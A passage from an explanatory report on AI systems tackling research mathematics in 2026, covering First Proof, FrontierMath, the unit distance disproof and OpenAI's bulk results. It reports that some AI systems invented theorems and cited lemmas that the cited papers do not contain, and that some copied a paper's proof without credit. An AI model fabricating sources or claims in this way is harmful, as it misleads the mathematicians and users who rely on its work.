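Astra's proof is surprisingly short. Take a network with L links and arrange its points in every possible order. In each order, count the points linked to the first one. Each link contributes (n − 1)! in each of its two directions, so the total is 2L(n − 1)!. The main step is an induction showing that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, this total can be at most (k − 2) · n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives

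L ≤ (k − 2)n/2

so a network with more links must contain the tree. Mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades without finding this argument. Here the difficulty was evidently having the right idea, since the finished proof is not long.

The requirement to use Lean may hide some successes, because a model can use up its budget while formalizing a correct argument. Epoch AI gives the unit distance proof as an extreme example. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem it relies on.

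By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 25% is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because it counts solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. Still, within two months of the test's release, people or AI systems had solved 12 of the 63 conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's tests.

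## First Proof, FrontierMath and other tests on research questions

When an AI system fails on an open Erdős problem, nobody can tell how close it came, because the shortest proof might take five pages or five hundred. Olympiad problems are known to have short solutions, but they cover only a narrow range of school mathematics. Several groups have therefore built tests in between, mostly from research questions whose answers somebody already knows.

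The main danger with such questions is that the answer was in the model's training data or that the model can look it up. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, note that AI systems now search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they have solved a problem or found its solution. They chose questions from their own research that they had already solved, but whose solutions had never appeared online or in a talk. Other tests make different compromises. The table includes FrontierMath Erdős, the Lean test on open problems, for comparison.

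| Test | Does anyone know the answer? | What the model must produce | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Yes, but it is unpublished | A proof in ordinary language | Mathematicians |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes, but it is unpublished | A number or formula | A program |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | No | A mathematical object or an algorithm | A program |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | A proof or disproof in Lean | Lean |

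### The first ten questions

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford started First Proof because the advertised achievements of AI "did not really reflect my experience as a mathematician", as he told the Harvard Gazette in *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). He and ten colleagues published ten questions with encrypted solutions on 5 February 2026 and unlocked the solutions on 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas from longer works. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less, because the organizers doubted that public AI systems could handle anything longer.

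Question 6 is one of the easier ones to explain. Suppose each point of a network has a number, and each link is scored by the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set S of points is ε-light if, for every choice of numbers, the links with both ends in S contribute at most a fraction ε of the total score. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network of n points has an ε-light set of at least cεn points. If every pair of points is linked, a set of two or more points is ε-light exactly when it has at most εn points. A set with no links inside it is ε-light for any ε. The difficulty is that the same c has to work for every network between these extremes.

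The organizers gave public models one attempt at each question. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two were correct.

OpenAI did better with a model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the OpenAI researcher James Lee recalls that the model solved two questions over the first weekend and at least three more as its training continued. OpenAI at first thought six of its proofs were probably correct, then withdrew the one for question 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

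OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. For some questions, they picked the best of a few attempts. Suggesting which strategy to retry steers the model, so the five proofs were not clearly autonomous.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, the research agent it had tried on 700 Erdős problems. According to the company's own report, most of the experts who assessed Aletheia's answers accepted six of them. These totals are based on informal opinion, because the organizers did not grade the entries. They also did not enforce rules about human help.

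Even checking the proofs was difficult. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two Aletheia proofs, apparently both for question 7. One contained a well-hidden error about multiplicity, and a second argument in the same text depended on the faulty one. The other proof was valid, but an automatic checker failed to confirm it in three runs. The checker succeeded only after the researchers spelled out an assumption and provided a sketch of the reference solution.

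### Thirty referees and four systems

For the second round, in June 2026, the organizers ran all the tests themselves, using the procedure described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each system received ten new problems, with known proofs of up to eight pages, and had 24 hours to answer without human help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the anonymous solutions, with at least two reading each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had faults so minor that nobody would need to review the corrections.

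The entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check their work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, solved five each, and Princeton's Momus solved one. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. Of the 39 solutions, the referees passed 17, rejected 19 and judged that three needed major revisions.

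The problem contributors had written down in advance what made their questions difficult, and for seven problems they estimated the human effort.

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2, discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for the older theorem it adapts | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
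| 5, a randomly disturbed heat equation | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

The problems that took people longest were not the ones that the most systems failed to solve, which suggests that long horizons were not the main obstacle. Two systems solved the lattice problem, which had taken two mathematicians months, but none made substantial progress on the geometry problem, which Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks of part-time work. Seven problems are too few to settle the matter, and human time includes false starts that don't appear in the finished proof. Still, the availability of a similar argument seems to have mattered more than how long people had worked on the problem.

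Problem 2 is the clearest case. Richard Schwartz had proved in a 2025 paper that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. His question replaced smooth bands with surfaces made of flat triangles, so that no system could just quote the theorem. Three systems passed by adapting his proof to these surfaces. Two of them kept his labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper, which the referees considered close to plagiarism.

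### How the proofs failed

Problem 3 shows the range of outcomes. It starts with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For each weight, a separate coin is tossed that lands heads with probability p. The weights whose coins land heads are added up, giving a total that averages p. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

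The value p = 0.4 fails. With three weights of 1/3, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, and the probability of that is

3 · 0.4² · 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is less than 0.4. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, suspected that the property might hold for every p up to 1/3. They could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to an unsolved conjecture about sums of real numbers.

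ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the property for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for p = 2/k appeared to be new, and the referees passed the solution although it left most values of p undecided. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the Los Angeles harness claimed much more. Each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers, but the papers contained neither. The referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. One of ChatGPT's lemmas would have implied a form of another open conjecture.

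On Guth's problem, ChatGPT invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to one of Guth's papers and deduced the result in a few lines. On Problem 5 it made a subtler error, using a theorem that holds for almost all starting conditions as if it held for all of them, and so skipped the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues describe this as a recurring fault in the AI solutions, which worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones.

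ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 was the best result of the round. The task was to decide whether a heat equation with random noise and a very irregular extra force can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, using a different approach from the human solution, and obtained a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

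ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117, or about $23 for each one that passed. ProofCouncil, which relies mainly on the same model, cost $3,186, or $531 per pass. Of that total, $951 went to its rejected answer to Guth's problem. These figures exclude the referees' work. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, told Scientific American (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*) that grading an AI solution was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

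### The October round

The third round used problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. It also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the remaining scores from the organizers' report. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five and solved three of the other five. Humanize solved none. It is based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the referees thought generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025.

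| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models on their own | GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| Problems solved out of ten | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Cost of all ten answers | Not stated | $117 | $36 |

The problems changed each time, so a difference of two or three could partly be luck. The comparison may also understate the improvement, because the test became harder as the models improved. Before the second round, the organizers checked that several leading models could not solve the problems within 30 minutes.

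Astra cost about $5 per correct solution, less than a quarter of what ChatGPT cost in June. Citations were still a weakness, and only four of Astra's ten solutions adequately credited earlier work. Seven of ProofCouncil's solutions did. ProofCouncil used Astra as its main model and cost $1,888 in total.

### Questions with a single answer

First Proof needs a new set of problems and dozens of experts for every round. Epoch AI's FrontierMath avoids this because each answer is a number or formula that a program can compare with the correct one. Its several hundred unpublished problems typically take specialists hours or days, and the hardest are in Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

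An answer of this kind is weaker evidence than a proof. The olympiad problem about Matilda's tiles would suit the format because its answer is a single number, 2,112. A model could work out the smallest number of tiles for a few small grids, guess the formula and apply it to the full grid. It would get full marks without showing why fewer tiles are impossible, which is the main part of a proof. A large or complicated answer is almost impossible to guess blindly, but a model could still guess it from a pattern.

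Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

The first percentage is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI released in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI's page on the new set, says that the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that solved a faulty problem correctly could have lost the point, so the early scores may have been too low. But the best model of July 2025 failed on about 95% of Tier 4, so even if 42% of that tier was also faulty, more than half of its problems were sound ones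 that the model could not solve.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) found a similar rise within a single project. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians contributed 100 research-level questions with unique answers. The best model solved 44 in a single run at the first stage of testing and 91 at the fourth. In the later run, the model could search the web and execute code, so the improvement did not come only from better reasoning.

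### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* keeps the automatic checking but uses problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It presents the first 14, which their contributors graded as moderately interesting, solid results, major advances or breakthroughs. Contributors also guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician would need for an even chance of success. Their answers ranged from one to four weeks at the low end to three to ten years at the high end, though they warned that such guesses might be no better than noise.

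One of the major advances would be a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have a particular kind of symmetry. The roots of x² − 2, for instance, are √2 and −√2, and exchanging them preserves every algebraic relation between them that uses only rational numbers. For the polynomial of degree 23, the rearrangements of the roots that preserve these relations must form a structure called the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly test any proposed polynomial, but no known method, including very large searches, can find one that works. One breakthrough would be an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself just once.

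GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but they made little progress on the actual problems. Sometimes they recognized a problem as open and gave up, which Barreto and Price had tried to prevent with their prompts for Erdős problems. By the time OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI had announced the second solution to a problem in the collection, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

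Ideally, Epoch AI would have used a random sample of all unsolved problems. Automatic checking favours concrete questions over those that need new theory, and some of the problems may have no solution in the required form. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes OpenConjecture, a test closer to that ideal, which randomly samples conjectures by human mathematicians.

### A climb or a jump

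Scores on questions with known answers climbed over many months. First Proof shows this for proofs, and FrontierMath Tier 4 shows it for short answers. Manso, Mayrink Verdun, Thompson and colleagues reportedly found that scores rose from 2% to 35% across models from o1 to GPT-5.5, on questions published after the models' training data ended. Nothing in these results suggests that research ability appeared all at once in May 2026, when OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture.

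Some of the apparent delay also came from the time between training a model and releasing it. In February, OpenAI's unreleased model solved about five of the ten questions, while the public models solved two of the same ten. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five in June, on different questions and without anyone choosing among its attempts. Human help explains some of the February gap, but the evidence fits a lag of a few months between OpenAI's internal models and the public ones.

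AI has made much less progress on important open problems. Within weeks of its near-perfect Tier 4 score, Astra solved seven First Proof problems, yet it had solved only 3% of the conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom selected for FrontierMath Erdős. For every First Proof problem, a person had already found a proof of at most 12 pages using existing methods or a modest new idea, whereas an open problem may have no such proof. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), as of July 2026 even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques, and no AI system had developed a new theory to solve a problem.

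## The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom published a half-joking list of the top ten Erdős problems, because AI's early successes had led people to assume that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. A month later an OpenAI model settled one of the ten, the unit distance conjecture. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it (Alon and colleagues).

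### Erdős's grid

In 1946, Erdős used a square grid to get many pairs exactly one unit apart among n points. He counted pairs at a distance longer than the grid spacing, because some longer distances occur in more directions. For example, a step of length √65 between grid points can go in 16 directions, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Each point far enough from the edge therefore has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes this distance one unit, so a large grid has about 8n unit pairs, compared with about 2n when the grid spacing is the unit.

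The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of directions, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But the steps also become longer, and the grid has to be big enough to hold them. The best choice of primes gives about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is roughly 0.69. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1.

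Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, but mathematicians could prove only a much weaker limit. Two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so no two points can share three neighbours at unit distance, which limits the number of pairs to about n^(3/2). In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the limit to about n^(4/3), or about 100 million pairs for a million points, and this is still the best known. There was also indirect evidence for the conjecture. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* recounts that mathematicians had proved that under most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, the number of unit pairs is never more than about n log n.

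### The counterexample

The new construction gets more directions from the same primes. The point (a, b) can be written as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Among these numbers 13 is not prime, because 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), and both factors have length √13. The prime 5 also factors, as (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives, for example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are two of the steps of length √65. Each prime gives two choices of factor, so t primes give 2^t combinations.

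Now allow √3 as well as i. With ζ = (√3 + i)/2 and its mirror image ζ̄ = (√3 − i)/2, the number 13 breaks into four factors:

13 = (2 + ζ)(2 + ζ̄) · (2 − ζ)(2 − ζ̄)

Choosing one factor from each mirror-image pair gives four numbers of length √13, namely 3 + 2i, 3 − 2i, (7 + i√3)/2 and (7 − i√3)/2, so the prime 13 now offers four choices instead of two. Mathematicians call a number system extended in this way a number field. If every chosen prime breaks into f mirror-image pairs, t primes offer 2^(tf) choices. Erdős kept f at 1 and increased t, while OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and increased f.

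A larger field causes two difficulties. The first is that numbers of the form a + b√3, with a and b whole, come arbitrarily close together, so even a small disc contains infinitely many. The proof therefore gives each number f coordinates, found by exchanging the roots for their partners. For example, 2 − √3 is about 0.27, but exchanging √3 for −√3 turns it into about 3.73. No number in the system except 0 is tiny in every coordinate, so the numbers form a well-spaced grid in a space of many dimensions. The proof shifts a copy of this grid and takes the points whose coordinates all lie within a distance R of 0. It then uses each point's first coordinate, a complex number, as a position in the plane, and no two points get the same position.

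The second difficulty is that numbers in large fields may not factor uniquely. Some of the factors exist only as ideals, which are sets of numbers that stand in for a missing factor. Ideals fall into h classes, where h is the field's class number, so at least 2^(tf)/h of the choices belong to the same class. Comparing those choices produces actual numbers. Dividing each of these numbers by its mirror image gives one of the unit steps, a number of length exactly 1 in every coordinate.

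Suppose that h is at most H^f for some constant H, and let γ = t log 2 − log H. There are then at least e^(γf) unit steps. Some of them lead out of the region, but if R is large enough, each point still has on average at least e^(γf/2) neighbours at unit distance. The number of points n is at most e^(Bf) for another constant B, so f is at least (log n)/B, and the number of pairs is at least

½ · n^(1 + γ/(2B))

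If γ is positive, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however large n becomes, and the conjecture is false.

The remaining step is to find fields with ever larger f in which γ stays positive. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, whose class numbers grow slowly enough. A group of symmetries with d generators describes the tower, and the tower is infinite if these generators satisfy at most d²/4 relations. Forcing a prime to split completely in every field of the tower adds three relations. The proof starts from ℓ auxiliary primes, which allow about ℓ²/100 split primes, while log H grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so t log 2 exceeds log H for large ℓ.

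The model's proof does not give a value for the exponent. Alon and colleagues simplified it to use a single split prime, 101, and obtained an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised it to 1.014 on the day of the announcement. By July it had reached about 1.036, according to Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). Taken at face value, the formulas suggest that even this construction overtakes Erdős's grid only when n has about a hundred million digits, so nobody was going to find it by experimenting with small sets of points.

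### The known parts and the new one

Most of the proof's parts were already in the literature. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, more than the proof needs. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about ideal classes. Other mathematicians had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, but those problems concern spaces of many dimensions, where a grid with many coordinates is an obvious choice. The new step was to let the number of coordinates grow without limit for a question about the plane.

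Will Sawin explains why specialists had little reason to try a sequence of larger and larger fields. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix a larger field and add primes as Erdős did. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests that letting the fields grow would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

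A second AI construction makes the advance look smaller. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic employees said after OpenAI's announcement that their model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem, often by a different route. Tao compares the three constructions on a single scale.

| | Primes | Size of the field | Unit pairs, roughly |
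|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | More and more | Fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | More and more | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI | Fixed | Grows | n^(1 + δ), with δ fixed |

The Mythos construction uses only square roots of ordinary primes instead of the Golod–Shafarevich towers. It refutes the precise bound Erdős stated in 1946, but not the looser version, n^(1+o(1)), because its exponent still tends to 1. Tao can easily imagine that somebody could have found the Mythos construction first, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's grid, and later improved it into OpenAI's.

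### How OpenAI found it

On OpenAI's account, the result is autonomous. The company says that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. In the prompt, which OpenAI has published, another AI asked for a proof or a disproof of the 1946 bound, without favouring either, and warned that partial progress would not count. People studied the answer only after an AI grading system had rated it very likely correct. OpenAI also published the model's original answer, which is about three pages long. The longer paper is a reorganized version, with references and explanations that people added with the help of AI tools.

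OpenAI disclosed much less about its failures. It said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. It later measured how often its models could solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of inference compute, but it chose that problem because a model had already solved it. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in Alon and colleagues that the result leaves out all the occasions on which AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

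OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* gives some idea of the search, although it is an edited summary and may make the reasoning look tidier than it was. The model first checked whether a loophole in the wording would settle the question. It then tried several constructions. One takes d unit steps in different directions and uses every possible sum of them as a point, which gives n = 2^d points but only about ½ n log₂ n unit-distance pairs. Another uses powers of the number (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, but this turned out to be a weak version of Erdős's grid. The model also considered upper bounds from several areas of geometry and found none strong enough. It turned to number fields on the idea that the best point sets might need coordinates that are extremely complicated algebraic numbers, and that this might lead to counterexamples. Arul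 Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture, and that it worked quite methodically once it had the crucial idea.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports a later attempt by many agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. After 15 rounds of passing on partial results and failed attempts, the agents produced a 22-page draft with the same central design as OpenAI's proof. The researchers already knew the conjecture was false, so this is weaker evidence than a first discovery. But if the draft is sound, a publicly available model could reach the idea when given enough inference compute and a record of its failed attempts.

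### Sums and products

About a week after the announcement, four mathematicians used the idea to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures. He had conjectured that pairs of numbers from a large set of N numbers always have close to N² different sums or close to N² different products. If a number may be paired with itself, the set 1, 2, 3, 4 has 7 different sums and 9 different products. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has only 7 products but 10 sums, the most that four numbers can have.

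Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, construct arbitrarily large sets of N numbers with at most N^(2−c) distinct sums and at most N^(2−c) distinct products, where c is a fixed positive number. They multiply a box of evenly spread numbers, which has few sums, by a set of numbers with few products. Among the whole numbers this method reduces the counts very little, because a set with few products, such as the powers of 2, spreads out too quickly. Fields of growing size contain much denser sets with few products. The reduction is still tiny, with c around 0.0000009 in their rough calculation, and the conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest.

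Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's result inspired them to look again at large number fields. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested a short argument that replaced a more complicated published result. Otherwise the main ideas were human, and their proof needed far less number theory than the model's. Sawin describes serious obstacles to using the method for unit distances in three dimensions or for the related question of how few different distances n points can have. The method also does not lower the n^(4/3) limit. Tao notes that this limit is the true maximum if a parabola replaces the unit circle, so any improvement has to use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

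### Was there a new idea?

People who think AI only recombines existing work can point out that none of the disproof's ingredients was new. W. T. Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture, which he thought would have required a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try larger and larger fields while keeping the primes small. More might be needed, but he guesses that the series is much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's 2015 theorem on distinct distances. Bloom adds that the disproof brought no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof probably would have.

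Shankar disagrees with the recombination view and writes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. The construction could have been set up in many ways, with different sizes for the primes and the region, and he finds it intimidating even for someone who knows the answer. Daniel Litt, who found no earlier autonomous AI result exciting in itself, compares the proof to a few short, clever solutions by people, such as Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture in computer science.

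A reasonable standard for a new idea is a connection that specialists had reasons to dismiss and that others can use once they have seen it. Sawin's account of why the approach looked hopeless is evidence that the proof meets the first condition, and the sum-product paper is evidence that it meets the second. The proof introduces no new tool, but requiring one would also exclude much admired human work.

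Wood believes the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent reading the model's proof. But she sees no reason why anyone would have gathered those particular experts or why they would have agreed to try. Bloom similarly says that a person would have needed to work on the problem seriously, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with number fields and know the relevant theory. If they are right, the problem needed many hours of expert attention to an approach that looked unpromising more than it needed a rare insight, and AI can easily supply those hours.

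## Hundreds of results at once, August to November 2026

If many problems are open only because experts haven't given them sustained attention, as may have been true of the unit distance conjecture, AI systems should be able to solve them in large numbers. OpenAI tried this on a growing scale, publishing ten results on 1 August and results on 372 problems on 6 October. By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced answers to some of the central questions in the theory of computation.

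### Ten results for $2,000

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the August results to an internal version of Astra, which the public could not use until September. The results cover fields including high-dimensional geometry, group theory, quantum complexity and cryptography. Some settle a question completely, while others make partial progress, such as a new limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

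Problem 183 in the Erdős catalogue is the easiest to state. It concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, six points are enough to guarantee a triangle whose sides all have the same colour, and with three colours it takes 17. Astra proved that the number of points needed grows faster than 2^k, 10^k or any other fixed number raised to the power k.

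Another result concerns groups, which are collections of moves where any two moves combine into a third and every move has another that undoes it. An infinite group is called sofic if rearrangements of finitely many points can imitate any finite part of it to any desired accuracy. Combining the rearrangements for two moves has to match the rearrangement for the combined move at almost every point, and the rearrangement for any move except "do nothing" has to shift almost every point.

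The whole numbers under addition are an example of a sofic group. If 1,000 points are placed on a circle, "add 3" can be a turn by three places. A turn by three places followed by a turn by four is a turn by seven, just as 3 + 4 = 7, and each of these turns moves every point. Larger numbers need a larger circle. Mathematicians had wondered for many years whether every group was sofic, and Astra constructed one that is not.

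Much of the construction came from earlier work. According to Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra's results on the ten maths problems?* (2026), specialists recognized two key elements from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, an author of one of those papers, said that Astra had found a creative way to combine them despite an obstacle that had prevented their direct use. He had been looking for such a mechanism since 2019. The unit distance proof also connected known parts in a new way.

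OpenAI at first wrote that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Within a week it replaced this with the weaker claim that Astra had solved or made progress on long-standing problems. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University found a key step of the sphere-packing proof in a 2016 paper he had written with Henry Cohn, and accused OpenAI of plagiarism. No journal or research-integrity body had ruled on the accusation when Il Foglio reported it. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it could not have tested OpenAI's original claim or Miller's accusation.

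Henry Yuen's experience gives some idea of how much Astra added. He had worked on games in which two players, who may share entangled quantum particles but cannot talk, each answer a referee's questions. If their best chance of winning one round is 90%, their best chance of winning all of n rounds can exceed 0.9^n when they receive all the questions at once, because they can coordinate their answers across rounds. In 2016 Yuen proved that this chance still falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n, and Astra proved that it falls exponentially. In a reaction quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen noted that the proof starts where his own left off and continues with techniques that are probably familiar to specialists in another field. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without getting far.

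Other models could do more than anyone had realized. Levent Alpöge gave the ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported that it had solved five of them within a day. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* mentions a *PNAS* study in which GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the unit distance result on its own. Some of the delay before August was therefore because nobody had asked existing models the right questions. However, Alpöge already knew that an AI system could solve all ten problems, so Fable's five out of ten is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfiltered list.

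OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, based on what it charges for its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. It referred to the "total number of tokens" for "these problems", which suggests that this figure covers all ten problems, an average of $200 each, though Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took it to mean $2,000 per problem.

The figure leaves out problems that Astra failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on any of them. The figure also excludes training the model, writing the manuscripts and translating the proofs into Lean.

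### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

When OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model in October, it disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The number of families is therefore a better measure of success than the number of manuscripts.

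The table uses percentages from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, so the smaller numbers are approximate.

| | Number | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solutions of special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |
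| Main results with a Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 3.9% |

Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, so the model did more than search for objects that break a conjecture.

The success rate could be higher or lower than 9.3%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the manuscripts it judged significant enough, so it may have left out some correct answers. Some of the published ones may also be wrong or already known. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with 45% from an earlier announcement.

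The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is publicly available. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. This average covers only the successes. If the failed attempts took equally long, the model used about 32 hours per published result, at a cost of roughly $1,000 to $11,000. Failures may well have taken longer, since a model can stop once it has a proof. But even several times this cost would be small compared with a mathematician's salary for the years that some of these problems had stayed open.

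OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The exceptions in October include a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which people also edited for readability, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The single-prompt claim doesn't specify how many times OpenAI ran the prompt on the same problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

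Reports differ on how many of the results have Lean proofs. Hindustan Times (2026) reported 127, or 34% of the 372, two days after the release. Leech and colleagues gave 42% on 10 October, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) has the same figure. Both figures are probably right for their dates, because OpenAI had said it would add Lean proofs as they became available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

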